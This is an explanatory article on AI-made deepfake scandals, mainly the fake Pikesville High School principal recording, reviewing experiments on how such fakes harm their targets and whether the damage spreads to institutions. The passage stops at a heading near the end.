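# When AI-fabricated scandals about one person damage the institution behind them

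## What a fabricated scandal is and what it means for it to reach an institution

A fabricated scandal is an accusation of wrongdoing against a real person that rests on invented evidence. People forged letters and doctored photographs for this purpose long before computers. AI adds the deepfake, which is video, audio or an image made or altered with AI so that a real person appears to say or do something they did not. Misleading footage made without AI, through ordinary editing or a false caption, is called a cheapfake and can also start a fabricated scandal. The person in the fake usually belongs to an institution, such as a party, a firm, a school or a regulator. The fake can harm that person without the damage spreading to the institution.

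### The Pikesville recording

Pikesville High School is a public school just outside Baltimore, Maryland, in a suburb with large Black and Jewish populations. In January 2024 its principal was Eric Eiswert and its athletic director was Dazhon Darien. Eiswert had started an inquiry into $1,916 of school money that Darien had authorised for a coach who was his roommate, and had told him that the school might not renew Darien's contract.

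On the evening of 16 January, two teachers received an audio clip by email. It sounded like a secret recording of Eiswert ranting about Black students and their test results, Jewish families who complained, and colleagues he wanted gone. One of the teachers told police that she had forwarded it to the media, to the NAACP (a civil rights organisation) and to a student who she knew would spread it, The Baltimore Banner reported. The clip was on social media about half an hour after the email, according to the facts a prosecutor later read out in court (Segelbaum and Griffin, 2025, *‘Life will never be the same’*). One copy neared two million views within hours, around 60 times the population of Pikesville, according to the BBC's *The racist AI deepfake that fooled and divided a community*.

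Eiswert told detectives the next day that he had never said these things and that he suspected both AI and Darien. The school system removed him from the school anyway. His union also called the clip an AI fake, and when the Banner printed that explanation, many readers took it for an excuse. Strangers threatened him, and police guarded his home.

In late April 2024 the county police chief announced "conclusive evidence that the recording was not authentic", and officers arrested Darien. One forensic analyst had found traces of AI-generated content in the clip, and another, Hany Farid of the University of California, Berkeley, had found signs of manipulation and splicing. A year later Darien entered an Alford plea to one misdemeanour, disrupting school operations, acknowledging the evidence against him without admitting guilt. The judge sentenced him to four months in jail, of a possible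 six. WCBM's *Former Baltimore County athletic director sentenced for child exploitation crimes* (2026) reported that he is now serving 20 years in federal prison for those separate crimes. Maryland legislators considered a ban on using AI to impersonate people falsely, but it did not pass, according to Newsday. Eiswert has led a different school in the county since July 2024. He sued the school system and Darien, and The Baltimore Banner later reported a settlement on undisclosed terms.

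The recording also harmed the school. Callers flooded the front desk and disparaged staff and administrators, not only the principal, and parents with ordinary business struggled to get through. Staff felt unsafe, the police sent more officers, and district officials ran the building for the rest of the school year. Police wrote that the recording "deeply affected the trust between teachers and the administration". The assistant principal, Kathryn Albert, who does not speak in the recording, sued in June 2026. According to The Baltimore Banner, she says that the public identified her as the "Kathy" whom the voice addresses, that parents and students called her a racist, and that people demanded her resignation.

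This is evidence of harm beyond Eiswert, but it doesn't measure that harm, because the angry callers were not a representative sample of parents and the police took their statements from frightened people. Some of the harm also had little to do with anyone's opinion of the principal. Teachers who thought the recording was genuine concluded that somebody had bugged the building, and one person began handling sensitive phone calls from a car in the parking lot. Almost any secret recording would have damaged trust among colleagues in this way, whatever the principal seemed to say on it.

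### What counts as a scandal

*The Aftermath of Political Scandals* (von Sikorski, 2018), a review of 78 studies, uses Esser and Hartung's definition of a scandal as "intense public communication about a real or imagined defect" that people agree in condemning. A scandal therefore requires an alleged breach of norms, publicity and disapproval, but the breach need not have happened. *Political Scandals as a Democratic Challenge* (Allern and von Sikorski, 2018) likewise counts "conjectured" violations alongside real ones, and notes that rivals sometimes stage scandals to smear each other. By this standard, Pikesville had a scandal from the first day, even though the police established in April that someone had fabricated it.

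A scandal is fabricated only if someone has invented evidence for it. A witness who honestly picks out the wrong man makes a false accusation, but nobody has made up evidence to support it.

Most political deepfakes are not fabricated scandals. In *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes*, Wack, Walker and colleagues (2025) sorted 70 deepfakes from the 2024 US presidential election by whether they looked realistic and whether they flattered their subject. Only 11.6% were both realistic and negative. Another 34.8% were negative but plainly unreal, such as a candidate drawn as a film villain. These mock people without accusing them of anything specific. The sample is small, but it is enough to show that deepfakes and fabricated scandals are far from the same category.

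### Trust in a person, an organisation and a system

A parent in Pikesville could have lost trust in Eiswert, who held an office, in the high school or the county school system that hired its staff, which are organisations, or in public schooling, which is a system. Political scientists distinguish similar levels of trust. *Misconduct by Voters' Own Representatives Does Not Affect Voters' Generalized Political Trust* (Kelly and Tilley, 2025) uses David Easton's division between specific support, for particular people in office, and diffuse support, for institutions and principles. It also uses Pippa Norris's idea that trust runs from the most specific kind (in one's own representative) to the most diffuse (in democracy), and that voters draw on the specific kind when they form a view of the rest.

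These levels often differ widely even when there is no scandal. The polling firm Gallup, which measured satisfaction rather than trust, found that 66% of US parents were satisfied with their own child's education and only 32% with the country's schools in general. The OECD's *Trust steadies but people still do not feel heard* (2026), a survey across 33 mostly rich democracies, found that 40% of people reported high or moderately high trust in their national government, and that trust in police, courts, local government and the civil service tended to be significantly higher. A finding that a scandal "reduced trust" is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies what people trusted less.

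A scandal about one person can have three outcomes for the institution behind them. Suppose, for example, that a mechanic at a garage charges a customer for a part he never fitted.

- Spillover is a change in how people judge an institution that an accusation against one of its members causes. Here, customers start to wonder about every bill the garage has sent them.
- Containment is the outcome in which the person loses standing and the institution does not. Customers ask for a different mechanic and keep bringing their cars.
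- A contrast effect is the outcome in which the scandal makes someone or something else look better by comparison. The honest garage across the road, which nobody had thought about much, now seems a treasure.

Containment requires that the person loses something. If nobody believes the story about the mechanic, there is no damage for the garage to contain. To show containment, a study that finds no damage to an institution therefore also has to show that the accusation damaged the person. Kelly and Tilley did this for the 2009 scandal over British MPs' expenses. They found that voters knew when their own MP was involved and thought less of that MP, but they found no loss of trust in politicians, Parliament or democracy.

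### Effect size and the transfer ratio

Studies use different scales, so comparing the person's loss with the institution's requires a common unit. The usual one is the effect size, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the answers are. As an invented example, suppose 200 parents rate a principal from 0 to 100 and the school from 1 to 7, and a random half hear a damaging clip first.

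| What parents rate | Average without the clip | Average with the clip | Standard deviation | Effect size of the loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The principal (0 to 100) | 60 | 44 | 20 | 16 ÷ 20 = 0.8 |
| The school (1 to 7) | 5.0 | 4.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 ÷ 1.0 = 0.2 |

The transfer ratio is the institution's loss divided by the person's loss, both measured as effect sizes. Here it is 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25, so the school lost a quarter as much as the principal. A ratio near zero means containment. A negative ratio means the institution gained, which is a contrast effect in its favour. The ratio can exceed one if people conclude that the individual was merely the one who got caught.

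The ratio is useful but easy to misuse. With 100 parents in each group, the school's loss of 0.2 has a margin of error of about 0.28, so the true ratio could be slightly below zero or as high as 0.6, even if the principal's loss were known exactly. Small losses make the ratio more misleading. If the person loses 0.05 and the institution loses 0.04, the ratio is 0.8, which looks alarming even though both losses are tiny.

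The ratio is meaningless when the personal loss is about zero. Von Sikorski, Heiss and Matthes (2020), in *How Political Scandals Affect the Electorate*, surveyed voters before and just after a scandal broke late in an election campaign. Among the candidate's supporters who knew most about the scandal, trust in other politicians fell, and this did not require a worse opinion of the candidate. It is better to report both losses and treat the ratio as a summary of them.

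### The steps from the fake to the institution

The damage has to pass through several stages, and it can stop at most of them:

1. The fake reaches people.
2. It harms the person it shows.
3. The harm passes to the institution.
4. The institution responds, by defending, suspending or dropping the person.
5. Somebody exposes the fake.

Many fakes never reach a wide audience. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025) found that deepfakes drew only 0.5% of all views on X, and that about half of those detected were benign or non-political. Fabricated items were less common but drew more views than most other kinds. Limited reach reduces the average harm to an institution. If a clip lowers opinion of a school by 0.2 among parents who hear it, but only one parent in ten hears it, the average drop across all parents is 0.02, which no ordinary survey would detect. Pikesville is unusual because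 a clip about one suburban principal seems to have reached nearly everyone with any reason to care.

The order is not strict either. At Pikesville, the school system responded within a day or so, before anyone could know how far the harm would spread, and its response may have added to that harm. Eiswert alleged in his lawsuit that his union gave the system an expert analysis within 48 hours showing that the audio was not genuine. He also alleged that the superintendent condemned the words in a way that implied Eiswert had spoken them, and that the system never corrected the record, according to The Baltimore Banner. The case was settled, so no court ruled on these allegations.

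Direct evidence on how harm passes from a person to an institution comes mostly from scandals that involved no forgery. Of the 78 studies von Sikorski reviewed, 67% used real cases and 31% used fictitious ones invented for the research. More than two-thirds relied on student samples, and most examined opinions of politicians or election results rather than institutions. Kelly and Tilley add that experiments expose people to scandals they would never otherwise have heard of, which probably inflates spillover, and that most non-experimental studies measure trust only immediately after the scandal.

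While people believe a fake, it should affect them much as a true story would, since they cannot tell the difference, so evidence from true scandals is a fair guide. The effects can differ once people doubt the fake, and the institution's options for responding differ too. Allern and von Sikorski contrast the expectation of spillover with an old argument that a scandal can raise trust in a system because people see it catch and punish the guilty. A fabricated scandal has no such guilty person, so an institution that quickly punishes the accused has punished someone innocent and will look worse when the truth comes out.

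A fake can also draw on people's existing suspicions about the whole group, which might make spillover stronger than in a true scandal of the same size. Alfie Malone, a Black resident of Baltimore who shared the clip, told the BBC that it matched what he thought people really felt about him and others like him. Some people who had believed the clip stayed angry after they learned it was false. Separate experiments address how long such impressions last and whether a correction removes them.

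Exposing a fabricated scandal can also reveal a real one at the institution. The Banner's reporters found at least 29 false claims on four of Darien's job applications, including some on résumés he had submitted to Baltimore County schools. The superintendent blamed loopholes in the hiring process and insisted that staff had followed protocol. Eiswert and Albert both sued the school system over its hiring of Darien as well as over the clip.

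## How much an AI-made fake harms the person it shows

Judging an institution's loss from an AI-made fake requires comparing it with the loss to the person shown, which several experiments have measured. In most of them, researchers randomly assign volunteers to groups, show one group a fake and another something genuine or nothing, and then ask everyone to rate the politician in the fake. The difference between the groups' ratings is the damage. Many researchers also ask whether people believed the fake, and belief and damage are less closely connected than one would expect.

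### Fake scandals about Elizabeth Warren and two Irish politicians

In autumn 2020, Barari, Lucas and Munger tested invented scandals about Elizabeth Warren, a US senator who had run for the Democratic presidential nomination that year (*Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, 2025). They hired a professional Warren impersonator to perform scripted remarks that resembled real hot-microphone gaffes, and worked with industry partners to turn the performances into deepfakes. A nationally representative sample of 5,724 Americans scrolled through a Facebook-like feed of real stories about the candidates. Some feeds also contained a fake scandal, as a deepfake video, an audio clip or text. Others contained a comic skit presented openly as an impersonation, a real attack ad, or nothing extra.

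The deepfake video deceived 42% of the people who saw it, the audio 44% and the text 42%, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. The rates were slightly different in the preprint (47%, 48% and 43%), where 30% of people thought even the skit, an open impersonation, was probably real, as Nieman Lab reported. So the fakes fooled only 13 to 18 percentage points more people than the skit did.

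The deepfake did modest damage. On a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), people who saw it rated Warren 4.53 points lower than people who saw no scandal. If the six groups were about equal in size, the preprint's test statistic corresponds to an effect size of roughly 0.13. The attack ad, a decades-old form of politics, did about as much harm, and the researchers found no significant difference between the two.

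To test what an amateur could achieve, Murphy, Ching and colleagues (2025), in *An average Joe, a laptop, and a dream*, asked a first-year undergraduate to make deepfakes quickly with easily available online tools. The fakes showed plausible but invented scandals about Simon Harris, deputy prime minister in 2025, and the opposition leader Mary Lou McDonald, and 443 people in Ireland took part in the study. Hedrih (2025), in *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters*, reports that a deepfake made with a paid service cut people's desire to vote for Harris by 23%, and that the audio version cut it by 31%. The researchers' own summary gives the largest drop as 20%, so the exact size is uncertain. The fakes of McDonald had no effect on voting intentions. Two stories are too few to explain why the fakes hurt only one of the politicians.

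When asked, between 76% and 78% of the Irish participants correctly identified the fake stories, though 33% called a true story fake. The researchers asked only after collecting the political ratings, so these figures describe people whom the question had already made suspicious.

### Fakes that viewers doubt

Michael Hameleers and three colleagues tested deliberately implausible fakes, whereas Warren's scandals were designed to be plausible. Their paper, *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026), reports two experiments they ran in 2021 with over 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. The American fake made Nancy Pelosi, then the Democratic Speaker of the House of Representatives, appear to sympathise with the rioters who had broken into the US Capitol. The Dutch fake showed Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat,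 giving an extremist speech against immigrants. The comparison group watched a genuine political address. Participants answered three surveys, the second two days after the first and the third three days after that.

Petrova (2026) reports in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* that viewers in both countries rated the fakes as far less believable than the genuine speeches but still thought less of Pelosi and Buma. The damage was worst among the politician's existing supporters. Opponents' ratings barely changed, mostly because the ratings were already about as low as possible. This is consistent with the Warren experiment, in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to believe the scandal, because opponents can be readier to believe a scandal and still have less good opinion to lose.

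Americans who saw the Pelosi video twice rated her even lower, although repetition did not make the video more believable. The fakes did not change viewers' politics, and Americans who watched the fake of Pelosi praising the rioters did not become more favorable to the riot. By the last survey, most of the harm to both politicians had faded.

That recovery is good news, but it happened in an experiment where exposure to the fake ended with the survey. Participants' neighbours weren't discussing the Pelosi video, and newspapers weren't writing about it. The Pikesville recording was still in the news three months after it appeared. The harm in a case like that probably lasts longer than an experiment with one or two viewings suggests, but there is no good evidence on how much longer.

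The clearest numbers on doubt and damage come from an Austrian study run in spring 2023 and reported in *Beyond Credibility* (Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler, 2025). Each of the 802 participants saw one of four versions of a short Facebook video of Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. In the genuine version, she discussed Christianity in Europe. The other three supported the false claim that she mainly welcomed Christian refugees. One put a misleading caption on the genuine clip, one was a cheapfake that cut in audio from other interviews, and one was a deepfake in which she said so outright. The table gives each false version's difference from the genuine one as an effect size. For the caption and the cheapfake, the loss in her integrity rating is calculated from the published averages.

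| Version | Loss of credibility | Rise in the false belief about her | Loss in her integrity rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misleading caption | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Cheapfake | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| Deepfake | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The deepfake was the least credible version, but it was the only one that lowered von der Leyen's rating by a statistically significant amount, from 4.06 to 3.54 on a seven-point scale. The deepfake and cheapfake groups' ratings did not differ significantly, and the deepfake's own effect could plausibly be anything from 0.06 to 0.98 points, so the data don't show that deepfakes hurt more than cheapfakes. The result does show that a video can lower its target's rating even when it fails to convince people.

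### Why disbelief does not prevent harm

Even if viewers on average do not find a fake video credible, it can still harm the politician it shows, because a minority may believe it completely. Suppose that 30 viewers in 100 believe a fake and mark the politician down by 20 points, while the other 70 ignore it. The politician's average rating falls by 6 points, even though the group as a whole looks sceptical.

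The minority who believed the fakes cannot fully explain the harm, though. Fact-checks in the Pelosi and Buma experiments reduced belief further without restoring the ratings. In the Warren experiment, people aged 65 or older recognised the fakes as well as younger people did but reacted more negatively to them. Weikmann and colleagues found no significant evidence that the false versions spread the false belief about von der Leyen by being credible.

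In July 2022, Hameleers, Van der Meer and Dobber showed 601 Americans either a real video of Pelosi or one of three deepfakes of her, and asked them to write down their thoughts (*How Far Can Political Deepfakes Credibly Deviate from Reality?*, 2025). The researchers avoided words such as "credible" so as not to make people suspicious. Many people who distrusted the videos thought the footage was real but distrusted Pelosi herself. They thought she was acting, reading a script or speaking under duress. One wrote that she seemed "forced to make that video with a gun".

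Doubting a deepfake because the speaker seems insincere does not protect the person it shows. The viewer still believes she said the words, and also thinks she is dishonest. When asked to rate how believable the message was, that viewer may well give the same low score as someone who correctly spotted the deepfake. Such doubts are common, making up 40.0% of the doubts about the most plausible Pelosi deepfake and 29.6% of the doubts about the two implausible ones.

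Other viewers were unsure. One wondered whether Pelosi had really expressed those views or someone had doctored the video, and talked of doing some research. Most people in that position will never do the research, and they might reasonably lower their opinion of the person shown a little, just in case.

A fake can also remind people why they dislike someone, even if they don't believe it. One participant wrote "I don't believe for a second that she would say something like this" and then immediately accused Pelosi of caring only about money. This can't be the main way fakes cause harm, since the 2021 experiments found the most harm among supporters, who had fewer grievances to recall.

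Psychologists have proposed the sleeper effect as an explanation. People remember a message and the reason to discount it separately, and if they forget the reason first, the message becomes more persuasive over time. This may happen with some fakes, but it would make the harm grow over the following days, and the harm to Pelosi and Buma shrank.

None of these experiments can show how much each explanation contributes, because researchers can randomly assign who sees a fake but not who believes it. People who see through a fake differ in many ways from people who don't, so comparing the two groups afterwards does not isolate the effect of belief.

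### Implausible fakes do more harm per viewer

If a fake's harm depended on people believing it, more outrageous fakes should do less harm. Lucas argued similarly that as the event in a fake becomes more controversial, the fake becomes less credible and less able to cause a scandal. This conclusion came from a second experiment, in which the same American respondents tried to tell real news clips from deepfakes. Only 21% recognised a deepfake of Hillary Clinton making an uncontroversial point about her opponent's tax plan, while 89% recognised one of Donald Trump announcing his resignation before the election.

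*Distorting the truth versus blatant lies* (2024) offers evidence that a more credible fake does not necessarily do more harm. The experiment, with 1,187 people in the United States and the Netherlands, compared plausible and implausible deepfakes of a prominent Democrat. Viewers found the plausible one substantially more credible, but the implausible ones did more damage to the politician.

The comparison in the larger experiment may mix up how believable a fake is with how discreditable its content is. In the similar experiment of July 2022, the plausible deepfake had Pelosi say that Republicans and Democrats should come closer together, which is hardly discreditable, and 69.6% of viewers accepted it as authentic. In the implausible ones she attacked her own party or praised its opponents, and 38.5% accepted them. If the plausible video in the larger experiment was equally mild, that is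 part of the reason it did less damage.

The Warren scandals are a better guide to the case people worry about because they were both believable and discreditable. They lowered her score by about 4.5 points. On this evidence, fewer people believe an implausible fake, but it can still do harm. An outrageous accusation can hurt the target more than a mild one that more people believe, because each person who believes it thinks much less of the target.

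### Whether video does more than text

Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, seems to contradict Barari and colleagues, who are widely cited for the finding that deepfakes are nothing special. In an experiment with 2,085 people, fake videos that suggested a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal substantially worsened attitudes, emotions and voting intentions toward an innocent politician, but fakes in text alone did not. It made no difference whether the video was a cheapfake or a deepfake.

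Separating belief from damage removes much of the disagreement. The Warren parity result is mainly about belief, since people were as likely to believe a headline as a video. In the preprint's damage results, however, the video hurt Warren by 2.94 points more than the text did. The text alone hurt her by only about 1.6 points, too little to distinguish from zero. The margin of error on the gap between video and text is about 3.1 points, so the video may have hurt her by as much as 6 points more than the text, or no more at all. Barari and colleagues reasonably called this gap insignificant, but the pattern of measurable harm from video and none from text matches Dan's.

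Dan's politician was also fictitious. Viewers had no earlier opinion of the politician, so it is unsurprising if their views shifted more than those of Americans judging a senator they had watched run for president.

The remaining evidence is mostly about belief, and it doesn't show that fake video is reliably more convincing than other formats. Ching, Twomey and colleagues (2025), in *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, reviewed 22 studies and found only six that compared deepfakes with another format. Two of those found deepfakes more vivid and credible than text. The other four found no advantage in credibility or in planting false memories. One of the four, *You Won't Believe What They Just Said!*, tested 1,244 people in the Netherlands, who also found the deepfake less credible than authentic news on the same topic. Hameleers and van der Meer (2026), in *Beyond textual disinformation*, showed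 982 Americans false claims about the lost airliner MH370 and the Russian invasion of Ukraine, as text, as AI-generated pictures or as real video with a misleading context. Only the real video about Ukraine was more credible than the text.

The Irish experiment also had mixed results. People were more likely to "remember" an invented event from a deepfake than from text (14% against 6%, and 25% for the paid-service version), but Murphy and colleagues concluded that the deepfakes were not consistently more effective than simple text. People seem to believe a fake video about as often as a fake headline, but the video probably hurts the target somewhat more. In the one case where the extra harm can be estimated, it is a few points out of 100.

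### Older fakes and current tools

All the deepfakes with detailed damage figures are old for such a fast-changing technology. The Warren videos date from 2020. The Pelosi and Buma videos of 2021 used voice actors and had minor visual glitches. For the 2023 von der Leyen video, the researchers hired a voice imitator and matched her lips to the recording with a phone app. Better tools remove some of the flaws that made viewers suspicious, but a politician saying something wildly out of character can still make them doubt a video.

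Two results suggest that credibility will rise as flaws disappear. *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026) reports that artifacts in deepfaked faces and voices subtly but measurably reduce a video's credibility. Researchers at Utah Valley University found that people rated deepfakes at least as credible as the real videos, according to KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media*. The participants most confident in their own judgement were three times as likely to be wrong. That study tested persuasion, not scandals, so it provides little evidence of how much a more convincing fake would hurt its target.

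The Irish study hints that better deepfakes don't necessarily do more harm. The paid service made better deepfakes and nearly doubled the rate of false memories, but it did not damage Harris more than a plain audio clip did. Higher quality clearly changed what people thought had happened, but its effect on their votes is much less clear.

A preprint on newer generative AI, *AI-Generated Explicit Deepfakes Damage Politicians’ Perceived Leadership Competence, Trustworthiness and Electoral Prospects*, tested 1,904 Americans with a mock social media feed. Some saw sexually explicit AI-generated images of a fictitious politician, and others saw private or neutral ones. The explicit images lowered trust, warmth towards the politician, perceived competence and leadership, and willingness to vote for the politician. Male politicians lost more than female ones, which the researchers had not expected.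 Explicit images are a borderline case of fabricated scandal because they need not accuse anyone of wrongdoing, but they lowered perceived competence even though they show nothing relevant to it.

### The institution that nobody measured

Every target in these damage experiments was a politician, and a senator with a national following and a party behind her is a poor stand-in for a school principal like Eric Eiswert. Researchers also rarely asked about anyone except the target. Of the 22 studies that Ching and colleagues reviewed, only the Dutch experiment *Do microtargeted deepfakes have real effects on political attitudes* lists opinion of the politician's party as an outcome.

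The von der Leyen experiment tested only indirectly whether a fake about one person damages the institution behind them. Besides the false claim about her, participants judged three statements about the European Union, including one that most EU politicians oppose admitting Muslim refugees. The false versions did not significantly change agreement with any of the three. The harm therefore seems not to have spread to the EU, but participants judged factual claims rather than rating their trust in it, and with about 200 people per version the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

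The effect on the institution is likely to be small. Suppose the institution loses a quarter as much as the person. If the person loses 0.30, as von der Leyen did, the institution loses 0.075, and researchers would need about 2,800 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that loss. If the person loses only 0.13, as Warren did, researchers would need about 15,000 in each group.

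## How people generalise from one member to the whole group

The deepfake experiments hardly measured institutions, so the best account of how harm passes from a person to a group comes from older psychology. In *Constructing reality and its alternatives*, Schwarz and Bless (1991) proposed the inclusion/exclusion model to explain why thinking about one member of a group sometimes moves opinion of the group towards that member and sometimes away.

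### The inclusion/exclusion model

When a pollster asks people what they think of their county's school system, most form an opinion on the spot from what comes to mind. That always includes some things, such as the school their own children attend, but it can also include a scandal they think of only because it was just in the news. People who already have a settled opinion can recall it, so the scandal should make little difference to their answer.

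When people judge a group from examples, they usually count each example as part of the group unless something prompts them to set it apart. Each example they include shifts their judgement of the group towards it, so a crooked official makes the whole agency seem more crooked. This effect, called spillover, is weaker when people have more other information to draw on.

When people set one member apart from the group, that member can push their judgement of the group in the opposite direction. This can happen through subtraction, where the member's good or bad qualities no longer count towards the group's rating. It can also happen through comparison, where people judge the rest of the group against that member, and almost anyone looks honest compared with someone dishonest.

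Schwarz and Bless tested the sorting step with Richard von Weizsäcker, Germany's widely respected president. He had belonged to the conservative Christian Democrats for decades, but his office kept him out of party politics. The researchers asked some students which party he had been a member of for more than 20 years, which invited them to count him in. They asked others which office set him apart from party politics, and asked a third group nothing about him. All the students then rated Christian Democratic politicians on a scale from 1 to 11. The rating was 6.5 among those asked about his party, 5.2 among those asked nothing about him, and 3.4 among those asked about his office. The original report, *Context effects in political judgement*, lists 146 participants.

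 The questions taught nobody anything new about Weizsäcker or his party. They only changed whether he counted.

Other students rated the rival Social Democrats, who scored 6.2 or 6.3 whichever question came first. Students were therefore not judging politicians in general against Weizsäcker, and the Christian Democrats had just lost the credit he brought them.

People seem to use an example as a standard of comparison only when they have thought about it in terms of the quality they then judge. In another experiment, Schwarz and two colleagues asked people how typically German wine, coffee and milk were. People gave higher ratings after estimating how often Germans drink vodka than after estimating how often they drink beer (5.4 against 4.4, where 9 meant very typical). Estimating the calories in vodka or beer made no such difference. By this logic, a bribery scandal should make other officials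 look more honest, but not cleverer.

### A scandal and 32 students

Bless and Schwarz also applied the model to a real scandal in *Scandals and the public's trust in politicians* (1991). They used the Barschel affair, a West German scandal with some resemblance to Watergate. The culprits were Christian Democrats and the victims Social Democrats, so the researchers recruited only students who had reported no party preference, 32 in total.

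Half the students began by writing down the names of politicians involved in the affair, and the other half did this last. All of them rated, from 1 to 11, how trustworthy they found politicians in general and three well-known politicians who had no part in the affair. Half rated politicians in general first and half rated the three individuals first, so each of the four groups had eight students.

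| What the students rated | Not reminded of the scandal | Reminded of the scandal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Politicians in general, rated first | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Three specific politicians, rated first | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Politicians in general, rated second | 4.1 | 5.5 |
| Three specific politicians, rated second | 4.0 | 3.5 |

The first two rows match the model's predictions. The culprits belong to the category "politicians", so they made politicians as a group look worse. They are not part of any other individual, so they made the three individuals look better, though this gain narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

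The third row makes spillover harder to measure. Students who had already rated the three individuals favourably carried that view over to politicians in general, so the reminder of a scandal *raised* their trust in the group. A pollster could have reported either result, depending on the order of the questions.

Bless and Schwarz expected a contrast effect to help only politicians whom people already know. With little else to go on, people would judge an unknown politician by their lowered opinion of politicians in general. If that is right, a scandal at a school might improve parents' view of a teacher they know and worsen their view of one they have never met. Familiarity does not protect a colleague whom the public connects with the accusation, as Kathryn Albert found at Pikesville.

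### How far to trust the result

The study had only eight students per group. Its published test statistic implies an effect size of about 1.05 for the drop in trust in politicians in general, but the true figure could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 2. The deepfake of von der Leyen lowered her own integrity rating by 0.30, and it is hard to believe that reminding students of a scandal they already knew about did more than three times as much harm to politicians as a whole. A study this small can reliably detect only enormous effects, so any statistically significant effect it finds is probably exaggerated.

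The students also never rated the culprits, so a transfer ratio can't be calculated. Trust in politicians may have dropped because students who had just listed several disgraced politicians used the question about whether politicians are trustworthy to condemn the ones on their list. The spillover might have been smaller if they had been able to condemn those politicians directly.

*Reducing context effects by adding context information* (Bless, Igou and colleagues, 2000) found the basic pattern again. Bringing an untrustworthy politician to mind lowered trust in politicians in general and raised trust in specific others. Schwarz was also one of the researchers, so this was not an independent check. *When political expertise moderates the impact of scandals on young adults' judgments* links the impact of scandals to how much people know about politics. Contrast effects, in which others look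 better by comparison, have also appeared in other studies, including the Scottish experiments of *Political scandals and vertical contagion in multilevel systems*, and rival firms sometimes gain from a competitor's scandal.

In 1991, Schwarz and two colleagues reported a closely related finding, that asking people how satisfied they are with one part of life before asking about life as a whole changes how closely the two answers match. FORRT's *Assimilation and Contrast Effects in Part-Whole Question Sequences*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists one attempt to repeat this, by the large Many Labs 2 project in 2018. The original difference between question orders was 0.48 on the researchers' measure, while the repeat found −0.07, a much smaller difference in the opposite direction. The experiment was not about scandals, but the failed repeat is a reason to doubt the carry-over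 between questions in the Barschel study. The idea that people judge a group partly by the members who come to mind is better supported than any number in the table.

### Typical members and exceptions

People more readily count someone as part of a group if that person seems typical of it. Bless and Wänke (1999) isolated the effect of typicality by choosing moderately typical examples and varying the instructions so that participants classed the same example as either typical or atypical. Participants judged the group to be more like an example they had classed as typical, and less like one they had classed as atypical.

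People are more likely to treat someone as an exception the further that person strays from the group. *Social Group Discovery, Structure, and Stereotype Updating* (Martinez, Krasner and colleagues, 2025) reports seven experiments in which participants learned the political opinions of several individuals, one of whom disagreed with the rest. When that individual differed on 25% of the opinions, participants placed them in a subgroup within the group. At 50% or more, participants placed them outside the group altogether. The underlying theory predicts that a moderate deviant changes people's view of the group most, while an extreme one leaves it intact. Earlier research on stereotypes, reviewed in the paper, found much the same. The experiments gave weaker evidence for this prediction than for the placement results, since the main measure supported it in only two of the seven.

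These were differences of opinion, not accusations of wrongdoing, so the percentages do not carry over to scandals, though the pattern might. The Pelosi experiments suggested that outrageous fakes can hurt the person shown more than mild ones do. If viewers also treat the person in an outrageous fake as an exception, the institution's loss might not grow along with the person's, in which case the transfer ratio would fall. Nobody seems to have tested this with fakes.

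Whether the accused seems typical of an institution depends on who is judging. To a parent who admired Pikesville High School, a principal ranting about Black students was a shocking exception. To Alfie Malone, the Baltimore resident who thought the clip matched what people really felt, it was closer to confirmation. People who already distrust an institution readily see the accused as typical but, like a politician's opponents, have little good opinion left to lose. People who trust it have plenty to lose, but also more reason to see the accused as an exception. The largest losses may therefore come from people in between, who had no strong opinion of the institution.

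People can also treat an example as separate because it is old. In an experiment that Schwarz and Bless describe, people who recalled good recent events rated their lives higher than people who recalled bad ones (8.9 against 7.1 out of 11). When the events were from several years earlier, people who recalled good ones gave lower ratings than people who recalled bad ones (7.5 against 8.5), because they saw the events as part of a different period and compared their present lives with them. An accusation against an institution's leaders of 20 years ago should likewise harm the present institution less than one against its current leaders, and could even make it look better by comparison.

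### Acts that involve the office

An official's affair reveals little about their agency, but giving the lover a job there is a misuse of the agency itself. Doherty, Dowling and Miller (2011), in *Are Financial or Moral Scandals Worse?*, tested how much this matters. According to Pacific Standard's *Scandals Do Drive Voters*, about 800 American adults read about Mark Jones, an invented state legislator. Some read that he had an affair, and some that he also hired his mistress as a paid policy consultant. Others read that he owed more than $25,000 in unpaid income tax, or that he also offered a paid job to the state auditor who confronted him about the tax, in return for not filing a complaint.

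People who read any of the four stories were less likely to vote for Jones than people who read of no scandal. The affair alone did the least harm, and the job offer to the auditor did the most. Without an abuse of power, the financial scandal hurt him more than the sexual one. Abuse of power substantially changed reactions to both.

The participants rated only Jones, so this is evidence about his loss. Extending it to the institution is an inference from the inclusion/exclusion model, though a reasonable one, because it is hard to treat a man as separate from the legislature when he used its payroll to do wrong. Such stories also draw attention to other people. Somebody had to approve the mistress's contract, and readers may wonder whether the auditor took the job.

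The Pikesville recording was of this kind because it gave parents who believed it a reason to ask how the school treated Black and Jewish children. Faked evidence of a private affair would not have raised that question.

Participants punished Jones about equally whether he belonged to their own party or the other one. Miller told Pacific Standard he was not convinced this held in real politics, since the story mentioned Jones's party only in passing. Bless and Schwarz had predicted that strong partisans would see a disgraced politician from their own side as atypical, which would protect the party. The election study by von Sikorski and colleagues gives some reason to doubt this, because the disgraced candidate's best-informed supporters lost trust in other politicians.

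### Other members who come to mind

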